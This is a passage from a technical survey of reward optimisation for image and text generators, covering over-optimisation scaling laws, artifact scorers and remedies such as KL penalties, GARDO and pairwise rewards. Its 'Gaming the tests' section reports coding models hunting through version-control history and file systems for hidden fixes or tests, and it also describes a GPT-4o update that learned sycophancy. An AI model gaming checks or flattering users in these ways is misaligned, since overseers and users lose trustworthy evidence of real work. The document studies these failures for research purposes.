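| Training images | Pass@1, both objects used in training | Pass@1, neither object used | Success on previously unsolved prompts, both used | Success on previously unsolved prompts, neither used |
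|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 26,000 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 78,000 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 95,000 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.13 |

At first, the model improved equally on familiar and unfamiliar objects, but only on prompts it already sometimes solved. It began solving previously unsolved prompts later, mostly those with objects it had practised placing. Practising the exact prompt made no measurable difference. This suggests that the model learned "left of" partly object by object, although the result comes from a single run with 13 to 17 unsolved prompts in each group shown.

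### What training loses, and the purple bear

Pictures for the same prompt became more alike after training. Their average distance, measured with the image-recognition network DINOv2, fell from 0.36 to 0.24. Among correct pictures alone, it fell from 0.34 to 0.24, so fewer mistakes can't fully explain the loss of variety. For position prompts, the trained model often produced the same layout in every picture.

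A version trained without the KL penalty had nearly the same overall score, 0.92 instead of 0.91, but solved different prompts. For "a purple bear", the original model draws a purple toy, which is marked wrong because the detector labels it a teddy bear. The model trained with the penalty still draws toys and scores 0 out of 32, while the one trained without it draws an animal and scores 32 out of 32.

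Without the penalty, every picture had the same pale background, and compositions became nearly identical. Performance on ten prompts fell more than 10 points below the original model's, compared with one prompt when the penalty was used. For "a white sandwich", the original model succeeded in 9 of 32 attempts, the model trained with the penalty in 27, and the model trained without it in 1.

The same detector supplied the training reward and scored the pictures, and no people rated them. This is a weakness of the whole study, as the purple bear also shows, since a toy bear may be a good answer to the prompt. The study covers only one base model and one training algorithm, so the division between skills may differ with other models or algorithms.

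### When choosing the best of several samples is enough

If the original model already succeeds sometimes, a developer can generate k outputs and keep the one that a checker scores highest. Zhang and Liu calculated how much of Flow-GRPO's gain this would recover, giving no credit for results better than the trained model's:

| Samples per prompt | Position | Other five skills | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
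| 2 | 12% | 46% | 34% |
| 4 | 26% | 76% | 59% |
| 8 | 41% | 90% | 73% |
| 32 | 63% | 97% | 85% |

Except for position, choosing among eight pictures is therefore a good substitute for training, and it leaves the original model and the variety of its pictures unchanged. But it requires eight generations and eight checks for every picture delivered, whereas a trained model needs one generation, so training becomes more attractive the more often people use the model.

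Repeated sampling is a workable substitute only if success isn't too rare. At a success rate of 50%, four samples include a correct one 94% of the time. At 1%, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of getting a correct one.

Selection also normally needs a checker at the time of use. A detector can count giraffes in any new picture, and tests can check a new program, but the answer to a new mathematics problem is usually unknown. A high pass@256 therefore doesn't make a base model useful unless someone can recognise the correct answer among its samples. Language models may be able to do without a checker. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) describes work by Karan and Du, who matched the performance of reward-trained models by repeatedly resampling a base model's answers, guided by the probabilities the model assigns to them.

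## How the reward and human judgement come apart

Early in training on a proxy reward, higher-scoring outputs are usually better. With more training, the score can keep rising while the outputs get worse, which is called *over-optimisation*. *Reward hacking* means scoring high by exploiting a flaw in the reward, for example by giving a trick answer that a judge model accepts.

### How true quality rises and falls

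Measuring over-optimisation with human judges would require new judgements at many points in many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised a language model against each one. They then scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

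They used two kinds of optimisation. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one, so no weights change. The alternative was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original. The gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

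where the original policy scores 0 and the researchers fitted a and b to the data. A larger a means a faster gain, and a larger b means an earlier decline.

For best-of-n, setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold reward peaks at d = a/2b, where it equals a²/4b. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is 1.25, at d = 2.5. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n−1)/n, so reaching this peak takes choosing among about 1,400 answers. The gain disappears at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers.

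For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b·d. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, it peaks at 1.8 when d is about 4.5, and is back to its starting level by d = 12.2. The small reward model's own score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so the decline doesn't show up in it.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, then tested it for n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be exact near the start, where its slope is infinite.

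Larger reward models allowed more optimisation. In the reinforcement-learning runs, a stayed the same for every size of reward model while b shrank. Reducing b from 0.4 to 0.35 in the example moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 6.4 and raises its height from 1.8 to 2.2. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, whereas training four times on the same ones made no difference.

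A larger policy gained less gold reward because it started with more, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same distance d. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, so d is not a fair way to compare different methods.

### What later work confirmed and corrected

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model, but they over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement-learning formula to them, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. A quadratic in d, as in the best-of-n formula, fits about as well, so there is stronger evidence that performance rises and then falls than that the curve has a logarithmic term.

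Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with spread s. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in quality is at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

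where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 7.6. Raising K above 7.6 then can't raise the limit, which is 3.90 times s, and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the data raises the limit only to 4.07 times s.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As the number of comparisons, M, grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward rose roughly in line with the square root of log M, which grows by only 40% over this range. With the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, so the data support steeply diminishing returns more firmly than the exact formula. The trend also held with noisy labels, about a third of which contradicted the gold model's ranking.

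Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a reward model as the standard of quality. The curves therefore show how much a small model's scores differ from a large model's, and the small model's scores could differ more from human judgement.

### Four causes

Random error in the reward is not enough to explain the decline. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both following bell curves with mean zero. An output with a score of x then has an average true quality of

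$$x\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If true quality and the noise in the score have equal variance, outputs that score 4 have an average quality of 2, and outputs that score 6 have an average quality of 3. Gao and colleagues conclude that this kind of noise makes true quality rise more slowly than the score, and that something else must cause any fall in quality.

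Their main explanation is that a reward model becomes unreliable away from its training data. If the longer answer was better in every pair it learned from, it may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, however long they get. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data, at lengths where longer answers are no longer better. On this view, larger reward models have a smaller b because their scores are more accurate on unfamiliar answers.

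Biased annotators cause a different problem, because a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still be the wrong thing to optimise. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. More comparisons from the same viewers would not have corrected this. Gao and colleagues can't measure this problem in their own experiments, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition.

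A reward also combines many qualities into one number. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains reward hacking mainly in these terms. Outputs that differ in truthfulness, tone and safety can get the same score, in which case training does not favour the better one. For example, a valid proof and an invented argument may get the same reward, and the invented one may be easier to produce. Wang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis that connects existing findings, and do not test it with their own experiments.

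Some conditions that matter to people have no scorer. An object detector may correctly count four giraffes in a picture even though one of them has five legs. Counting legs is not part of the detector's task, so more training data for that task would not help, but adding a scorer that checks anatomy could.

### Long answers and flattery

The classic example in text is answer length. In other experiments with the same kind of instructions, Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers even when a short one would have been better. Correcting for length doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* added such a correction to the training objective, which changed the relationship between divergence and win rate, but quality still declined, perhaps more than without the correction. Smaller models, and models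 kept closer to the reference, relied more heavily on length, which suggests that length is one of the easiest features to learn from preference data.

A model can learn flattery, or *sycophancy*, from the people who give it feedback. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, within days of its release because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. People often like to be agreed with, so the ratings may have been sincere, and a reward model that predicted them more accurately would have had the same fault.

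### Gaming the tests

When the reward comes from a test suite, a model can pass by finding the answer instead of working it out. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave frontier models hard programming problems in an environment with the answers removed. Nearly every model still looked for them. The models searched the project's history for the official fix, then inspected the version-control system's stored files directly. Some then searched the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or hidden tests. These attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems.

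Gui argues that models learn this behaviour in training environments that leak the answer. A comparison of related models offers some support, although records of what finished models do can't establish where the behaviour came from. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, which was trained from the same base model with verifiable rewards, did so in 13.9%. But DeepSeek-V3 had instruction training, so the rewards are not the only difference between them.

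Some models cheat far less than others. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had exploit rates of 0% and solved 86% and 89% of the tasks. R1-Zero had the highest rate, 13.9%, and like OpenAI's o1 it sometimes tried to change a task's constraints to succeed. A zero rate on tasks that a model can usually solve may be a poor guide to how often it would cheat on tasks that it can't, since Gui found that most attempts to cheat came on the hardest problems.

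How often a model exploits one kind of loophole also poorly predicts how often it exploits another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted four types of loophole in 21 text games, so that a program could detect when a model used one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 best combined few hacks with many honest wins. But hack rates varied widely between types of loophole, and even between different bugs of the same type. *EvalSafetyGap* similarly warns against combining hack rates from different studies, because the rates depend on what the model could inspect and what counted as an exploit.

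### Four rewards, the same faults

For images, the most systematic study is by Hong and colleagues. They trained Janus-Pro, which draws with tokens, on four reward settings:

- HPS, a scorer trained on human preferences;
- Grounding DINO, an object detector;
- ORM, a vision-language model trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt;
- HPS and the detector together.

Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, and the researchers tracked eight measures of quality and agreement with the prompt. Scores mostly improved on measures similar to the training reward. With HPS, preference and aesthetic scores rose while scores for correct objects and meaning fell. The measures began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. With the detector or ORM, object and meaning scores rose while preference and aesthetic scores fell. PickScore and UnifiedReward showed no consistent rise under any reward. Combining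 HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains.

Training on HPS produced pictures with vivid, oversaturated colours, and adding the detector did not remove them. The detector and ORM led to simple scenes with the objects in the centre.

All four settings had one fault in common. The pictures contained *artifacts*, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why the rewards hadn't discouraged these, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean and one faulty picture for the same prompt. They then counted how often each scorer gave the clean one a higher score, with half a point for a tie:

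| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Faulty picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
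| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

The existing scorers fail in two ways. HPS and the aesthetic predictor always rank the pictures, but close to randomly or in the wrong order. The detector and ORM usually give both pictures the same score. UnifiedReward gave tied scores on nearly half the pairs, but on the rest it was right 78% of the time, almost as often as ArtifactReward.

### ArtifactReward and its effect on training

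ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues' own scorer, is a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a carefully chosen question. The first version simply asked whether the picture had artifacts that looked unrealistic. An automatic procedure tested the question on about 200 labelled pictures, had a language model study the mistakes and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that worked best. One final version lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The reward is

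$$r=\frac{p(\text{no})}{p(\text{yes})+p(\text{no})},$$

so a picture scores 0.75 if the model considers "no artifacts" three times as likely as "artifacts". In one pair showing shoes and a chair, HPS scored the clean picture 0.329 and the faulty one 0.336. ArtifactReward gave them 0.75 and 0.27.

The researchers then added ArtifactReward to each training setting and to the combination of rewards from T2I-R1. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on the WISE benchmark, where GPT-4o rates the pictures. In each pair of figures, the second is with ArtifactReward added:

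| Training reward | Realism | Aesthetic quality | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| HPS | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Detector | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.54 → 0.55 | 0.47 → 0.49 |
| ORM | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.58 | 0.49 → 0.51 |
| HPS and detector | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.68 → 0.59 | 0.52 → 0.52 |
| T2I-R1's rewards | 0.59 → 0.65 | 0.67 → 0.60 | 0.52 → 0.54 |

Training on HPS alone is the clearest case of over-optimisation. It made the pictures more attractive to the judge but less realistic than the untrained model's, and it lowered the overall score. Realism improved in every other setting, usually with some loss of aesthetic quality.

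In the other rows, however, ORM and the combined rewards made the pictures more realistic even without ArtifactReward, and in the 1-billion-parameter model all four original settings did so. Hong and colleagues also found that training on the original rewards failed to improve ArtifactReward scores, which is different from lowering them. The study is therefore convincing evidence that these rewards leave artifacts in place, but weaker evidence that they create them. The benchmark results came from model judges, so the size of the improvement for human viewers is uncertain.

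### Tricks and a narrow style

Earlier experiments on diffusion models produced cruder failures. When Black and colleagues rewarded large compressed files for too long, the pictures turned into noise. When they used a vision-language model to reward the right number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number into the picture, for example "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. The vision-language model treated the writing as evidence of the count.

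They also saw a milder version while training on ImageReward. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the score from a separate aesthetic predictor began to fall within 25,000 scored images, though the pictures still looked good at 20,000.

Newer generators can fail in subtler ways. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) study what they call *preference mode collapse*, in which a generator settles on a narrow style that its scorer favours. Each picture may look good, but the faces, lighting and composition are similar even when the prompts ask for different ones. DRaFT's near-identical pictures, described earlier, are an extreme case.

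Their benchmark has 3,200 prompts, divided equally between faces, artistic styles, layouts, and lighting and colour. For faces, a recognition network measures how similar the generated people are to one another. The layout measure compares the positions of objects in several pictures for the same prompt. The researchers trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS-v2.1 with several methods:

| Model | Similarity of faces (lower is better) | Range of styles | Range of layouts | Range of lighting and colour | HPS-v2.1 |
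|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, untrained | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
| D2-Align | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.343 |

The two models with the highest rewards had the least variety, and human evaluators saw the difference too. When asked which model best reflected the requested variety in lighting and colour, 20 evaluators chose untrained FLUX 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

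D2-Align, the paper's own method, changes the reward. HPS compares a picture's features with the prompt's features. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to a prompt lowered the score of an overly glossy picture, bringing it closer to a human verdict. Instead of choosing such words by hand, the method learns a vector b that shifts the prompt's features e. Apart from some rescaling, the shifted features are

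$$\tilde e=(e-b)+1.5\,\big[(e+b)-(e-b)\big]=e+2b.$$

The method first freezes the generator and searches for the vector that gives its pictures the highest scores. It then fixes the vector and trains the generator on the shifted reward. The original pictures already score well under this reward, so the generator probably has less to gain from moving towards the glossy style.

D2-Align produced more varied images than untrained FLUX on all four measures. In another study, 20 evaluators compared images from five models for 100 prompts and chose D2-Align's as the best overall 48.2% of the time. But D2-Align's generator trained for 20 steps, compared with 300 for DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, and reached a lower HPS score. Some of the preserved variety may come from optimising the original reward less, although that would not explain why variety rose above that of untrained FLUX.

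### Which failures people can notice

Many failures in text and images have the same cause but differ in how much work it takes to find them:

| Cause of the high score | Text | Images | How a person can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature that often accompanies quality | Very long answers | Saturated colours, glossy surfaces | Reading or looking at one output |
| A checker that accepts a substitute | Finding the answer in a project's files | Writing the number "six" above eight turtles | Checking the record of commands; looking at the picture |
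| A condition that no scorer checks | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer | Extra limbs, bent objects | Following every step; looking at the picture |
| A narrow range of high-scoring outputs | The same solution every time | The same face or lighting every time | Comparing many outputs |

People can usually see the faults in a single picture, such as a third arm or a bear's head on a human body, even though most scorers in Hong and colleagues' test could not reliably penalise such faults. Text can be harder to judge, because a program that passes its tests may look the same whether the model wrote the solution or copied it, and checking a long proof takes expertise. Loss of variety is hard to notice in both pictures and text, because each output may be excellent by itself.

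Flattery has no close match among these image failures because users may have a reason to give unearned praise a thumbs-up, whereas viewers who see a distorted hand have a reason to reject the picture. Collecting more ratings from the same users can then reinforce the flattery instead of exposing it.

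## Ways to keep the reward tied to human judgement

Most remedies for over-optimisation either limit how far training can move the policy or change the reward signal. Researchers have tested some with human judges, but many only with other automatic scorers, which can have the same faults as the reward.

### What the KL penalty preserves

The usual safeguard is the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues measured its effect in their Flow-GRPO experiments. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, each with and without the penalty, and then generated pictures for the varied prompts of DrawBench. DeQA measures image quality, and ImageReward estimates how much people would like the picture:

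| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text rendering | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text rendering | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

On GenEval, the penalty did not lower the final score and prevented almost all of the loss in image quality. With PickScore as the reward, quality stayed high even without the penalty, but the images converged on one style, and different starting noise produced nearly identical images. Liu and colleagues note that PickScore overlaps with the measures they used to check quality, so those measures may have missed a decline.

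The penalty makes training slower. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared runs of equal length on the same model. After 2,000 steps, GenEval reached 0.94 without a penalty and 0.81 with a weak one. On a counting task, accuracy was 77% without a penalty, 56% with β = 0.01 and 41% with β = 0.04. With the penalty, Flow-GRPO matches the scores of runs without it only after longer training, and Liu and colleagues still saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

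The penalty's strength also has to be tuned separately for each model. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that SDXL made good pictures with a coefficient of 10, but the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 failed at that value and did best at 0.1. Testing each setting took 32 GPU-hours. The penalty also preserves the reference model's faults as well as its strengths, as in the example of the purple bear that stayed a toy.

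It is less clear whether the penalty does more than early stopping. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's text experiments, the two had similar effects. Liu and colleagues found a difference for images, where the penalised run reached the same high reward as the unpenalised one but produced better pictures. This may be because a picture can show the right number of giraffes without losing quality, so a policy can get much better at counting while otherwise staying close to the reference model.

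### Why text training often does without it

Methods that train on verifiable rewards differ in whether they use a KL penalty. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes the penalty as a common addition, and *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) keeps it to limit drift and stabilise training when data are scarce. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) and *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) write the objective without it, and DAPO drops it.

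There are two good reasons to leave out the penalty on distance from the reference model when an answer checker supplies the reward. A reward model is accurate only for outputs similar to its training data, but an answer checker works just as well on solutions the reference model would never have written. Learning to reason at length also moves the policy far from its starting point, and the GLM developers found that the penalty hinders this learning.

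A checkable reward isn't enough by itself, however. Without the penalty, Flow-GRPO's image quality fell most on GenEval and text rendering, which are both checkable tasks. How fully the check covers what people want matters more. A correct final answer is most of the value of a solution to a mathematics problem, but a picture can contain exactly the four giraffes requested and still be ugly. Aspects of text that the check doesn't cover can also suffer, as the readability of R1-Zero's reasoning did.

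### Anchoring the model to real data

The usual KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model on the policy's own samples. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that this comparison fails when it is most needed. If the policy starts to produce pictures unlike any real ones, the reference model's predictions are unreliable because it has had almost no training on such input. NVIDIA, which published the method, describes a video generator whose later checkpoints produced unrealistic noise textures even though the researchers used a much larger KL coefficient and the measured divergence stayed stable.

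Their method, DDRL, reverses the divergence and computes it on data:

$$J=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

The second term corresponds to the ordinary diffusion loss, up to a constant. The developers therefore train on the reward and on real pictures at the same time, and don't need to keep a copy of the reference model in memory. Pictures that the original model generated in advance can replace the real ones.

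Suppose half the pictures in the data are photographs and half are drawings, and a reference model has learned these proportions exactly. If the policy makes photographs 99% of the time, the usual divergence is 0.64 and the reversed one is 1.61. At 99.9%, the usual divergence rises only to 0.69, but the reversed one reaches 2.76. The usual penalty cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, however rare drawings become, whereas the reversed penalty grows without limit. DDRL therefore penalises the policy much more strongly for dropping any kind of picture found in the data.

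The reversed penalty does little to discourage strange pictures, though. If 90% of the policy's pictures follow the data and 10% are unlike anything in it, the divergence is only 0.11. Constant training on real pictures presumably does more to prevent strange ones. Earlier methods, including ReFL and Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues' training on 1.5 million prompts, also trained on real pictures, but without this theory.

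NVIDIA tested DDRL on video generators with 2 and 14 billion parameters, and on text rendering with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It held double-blind votes, measured the difference between the models' shares of wins, and reports that voters preferred DDRL to the other methods. The survey by Liu, He and Li reports a total of 10,000 human evaluations and more than a million GPU-hours. That makes it the largest human test of any remedy discussed here, although NVIDIA was testing its own method.

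### Penalising only suspicious samples

He, Ye and colleagues take a different approach in GARDO. They reason that a picture needs a penalty only if its reward is misleading, and they use other scorers to find such pictures. For each picture x, they compute

$$U(x)=w\big(r(x)\big)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}w\big(r_k(x)\big),$$

where r is the reward used in training, the $r_k$ are other scorers, and w is the share of the batch that the picture beats on a given score. The other scorers are the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. If a picture beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy but only 20% on aesthetics and 10% on ImageReward, U is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. If it beats 85% and 90% on the other two, U is about 0.08. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the pictures with the highest U, about 10% of the total.

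GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current policy whenever the divergence between them passes a threshold, or after a fixed number of steps, so the penalty doesn't hold the policy to an outdated standard. To preserve variety, it multiplies each positive advantage by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, which it measures with the image-recognition network DINOv3. If two good pictures both have an advantage of +1 and their distances are 0.3 and 0.1, the more unusual one gets three times the weight. GARDO leaves negative advantages unchanged, so the policy can't gain by making bad pictures that are unusual.

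These are the results after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval:

| Method | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, penalty on every picture, no division by the standard deviation | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
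| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO learned as fast as training without a penalty and avoided most of the loss in HPSv3, though its score stayed slightly below the untrained model's. PickScore and HPSv3 are fair tests because GARDO uses neither. He and colleagues also count the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward as unseen measures, which is harder to justify because GARDO uses both to choose which pictures to penalise. The diversity result has a similar weakness, since the training term and the test both compare pictures by the distance between their features.

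The lighter penalty also left the model freer to learn to draw more objects than its training prompts had asked for. After training on prompts with one to nine objects, the model trained with GARDO drew exactly ten objects 38% of the time when asked for ten, compared with 28% for GRPO without a penalty, 9% for GRPO with β = 0.04 and 1% for the original model. For eleven objects, GARDO's advantage over GRPO without a penalty was only three percentage points.

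### Combining several scorers

GARDO uses extra scorers only to find suspicious pictures. A more direct option is to include them in the reward, so that a picture has to satisfy all of them, which helps when the scorers have different weaknesses. Training on one score alone can lower others. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on only CLIP's score for 400 steps. CLIP's score rose by 7.3% and that of another scorer, ICT, by 6.2%, while two human-preference scores, HPS and HP, fell by 2.8% and 4.4%.

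Developers usually add the scores with fixed weights. Ba and colleagues argue that this encourages reward hacking because it sets the same target for every prompt, even though some prompts allow much higher scores than others. If even good pictures for a prompt can't reach the target, the generator can approach it only by exploiting flaws in the scorers.

PG-OT sets a separate target for each prompt. It first generates 50 pictures and finds the *Pareto frontier*, the pictures that no other picture beats on one score while at least matching them on the rest. If two scorers give three pictures scores of (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5), only the first two are on the frontier. Training then uses reward gradients to move the scores of weaker pictures towards nearby points on the frontier, which requires every scorer to be differentiable.

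PG-OT also removes scorers that damage the generated pictures. At fixed intervals, GPT-4o compares new pictures with examples of the early damage each scorer causes. If it finds a match, the system drops the scorer responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases, and the checks made up 0.4% of the training cost. In the main experiment, ICT and HP were the scorers left for the final stage.

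Ten annotators then compared pictures for 300 prompts, shown in random order. They preferred PG-OT to the untrained model 76% of the time, to a weighted sum of four scorers 80% of the time, and to training on HP alone 61% of the time. The smaller margin over HP suggests that choosing one good scorer provides much of the benefit. The method looks less successful on automatic scores. Only 17.1% of its pictures beat the untrained model's on all four scorers, though the best rival reached only 13.7%.

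Combining scorers can't reveal a fault that they all miss. In a 2023 paper on language models, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". When Hong and colleagues compared clean and faulty pictures, HPS and the aesthetic predictor both performed close to chance or worse, so their agreement would not have been evidence that a picture was sound. Adding a scorer that checks for the missed fault, as ArtifactReward does, is more useful than adding another that also misses it. Combining scorers can also slow improvement on one of the goals. When He and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80% text accuracy, 10% aesthetics and 10% ImageReward, text accuracy rose more slowly than with GARDO.

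### Comparing pictures in pairs

Some reward hacking may start with the way GRPO scales up small differences between scores. If four pictures score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303, their mean is 0.3015 and their standard deviation is about 0.0011. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Scores of 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 give the same advantages, although the differences are a hundred times as large.

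*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this an *illusory advantage*. The scorer may have almost no basis for ranking the four pictures, but the policy learns from the ranking as if it were certain, so even a slight bias in the scorer has a large effect. In the paper's experiments, training on HPSv2 made pictures oversaturated, and training on UnifiedReward made them unnaturally dark.

Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with the results of a tournament. A judge model compares every two pictures in the group, and each picture's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

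$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}(x_i\succ x_j).$$

GRPO also normalises win rates, which removes the wider spread that Wang and colleagues give as part of the reason for the benefit. If the judge ranks four pictures consistently, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and their advantages are again ±1.34 and ±0.45. Any benefit must therefore come from which pictures win and from ignoring how much they win by.

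Ignoring the margin removes the incentive to reach extreme scores. If a flaw in the scorer raised the fourth picture's score from 0.303 to 0.600, ordinary GRPO would raise its advantage to +1.73. In a tournament, its advantage would stay at +1.34, because a picture can't do better than win every comparison. Inconsistent verdicts can also cancel out. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three have a win rate of one half and there is no update.

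The judge may also rank similar pictures more reliably when it is shown them together, but the evidence is mixed. In the MMRB2 test described earlier, Qwen3-VL-8B did only slightly better this way, counting ties as half. A judge biased towards dark pictures will also still reward them in a tournament.

Wang and colleagues report a 5.84% improvement in the overall score on UniGenBench, their own benchmark, with larger gains of 12.69% on text and 12.04% on logical reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges the pictures, so these figures measure agreement with another model. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a group of 24 pictures has 276 pairs to compare.

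A change that takes much less compute is to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does for text. The advantages of the four close scores are then a hundred times smaller than those of the four widely spaced scores. He et al. found that this helped only a little. When they trained on GenEval without a penalty, it raised the HPSv3 score from 6.73 to 6.91, still far below the original model's 9.70.

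Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, go further by making small differences count even less:

$$A_i=\mathrm{sign}(r_i-\bar r)\,\lvert r_i-\bar r\rvert^{1+\gamma}.$$

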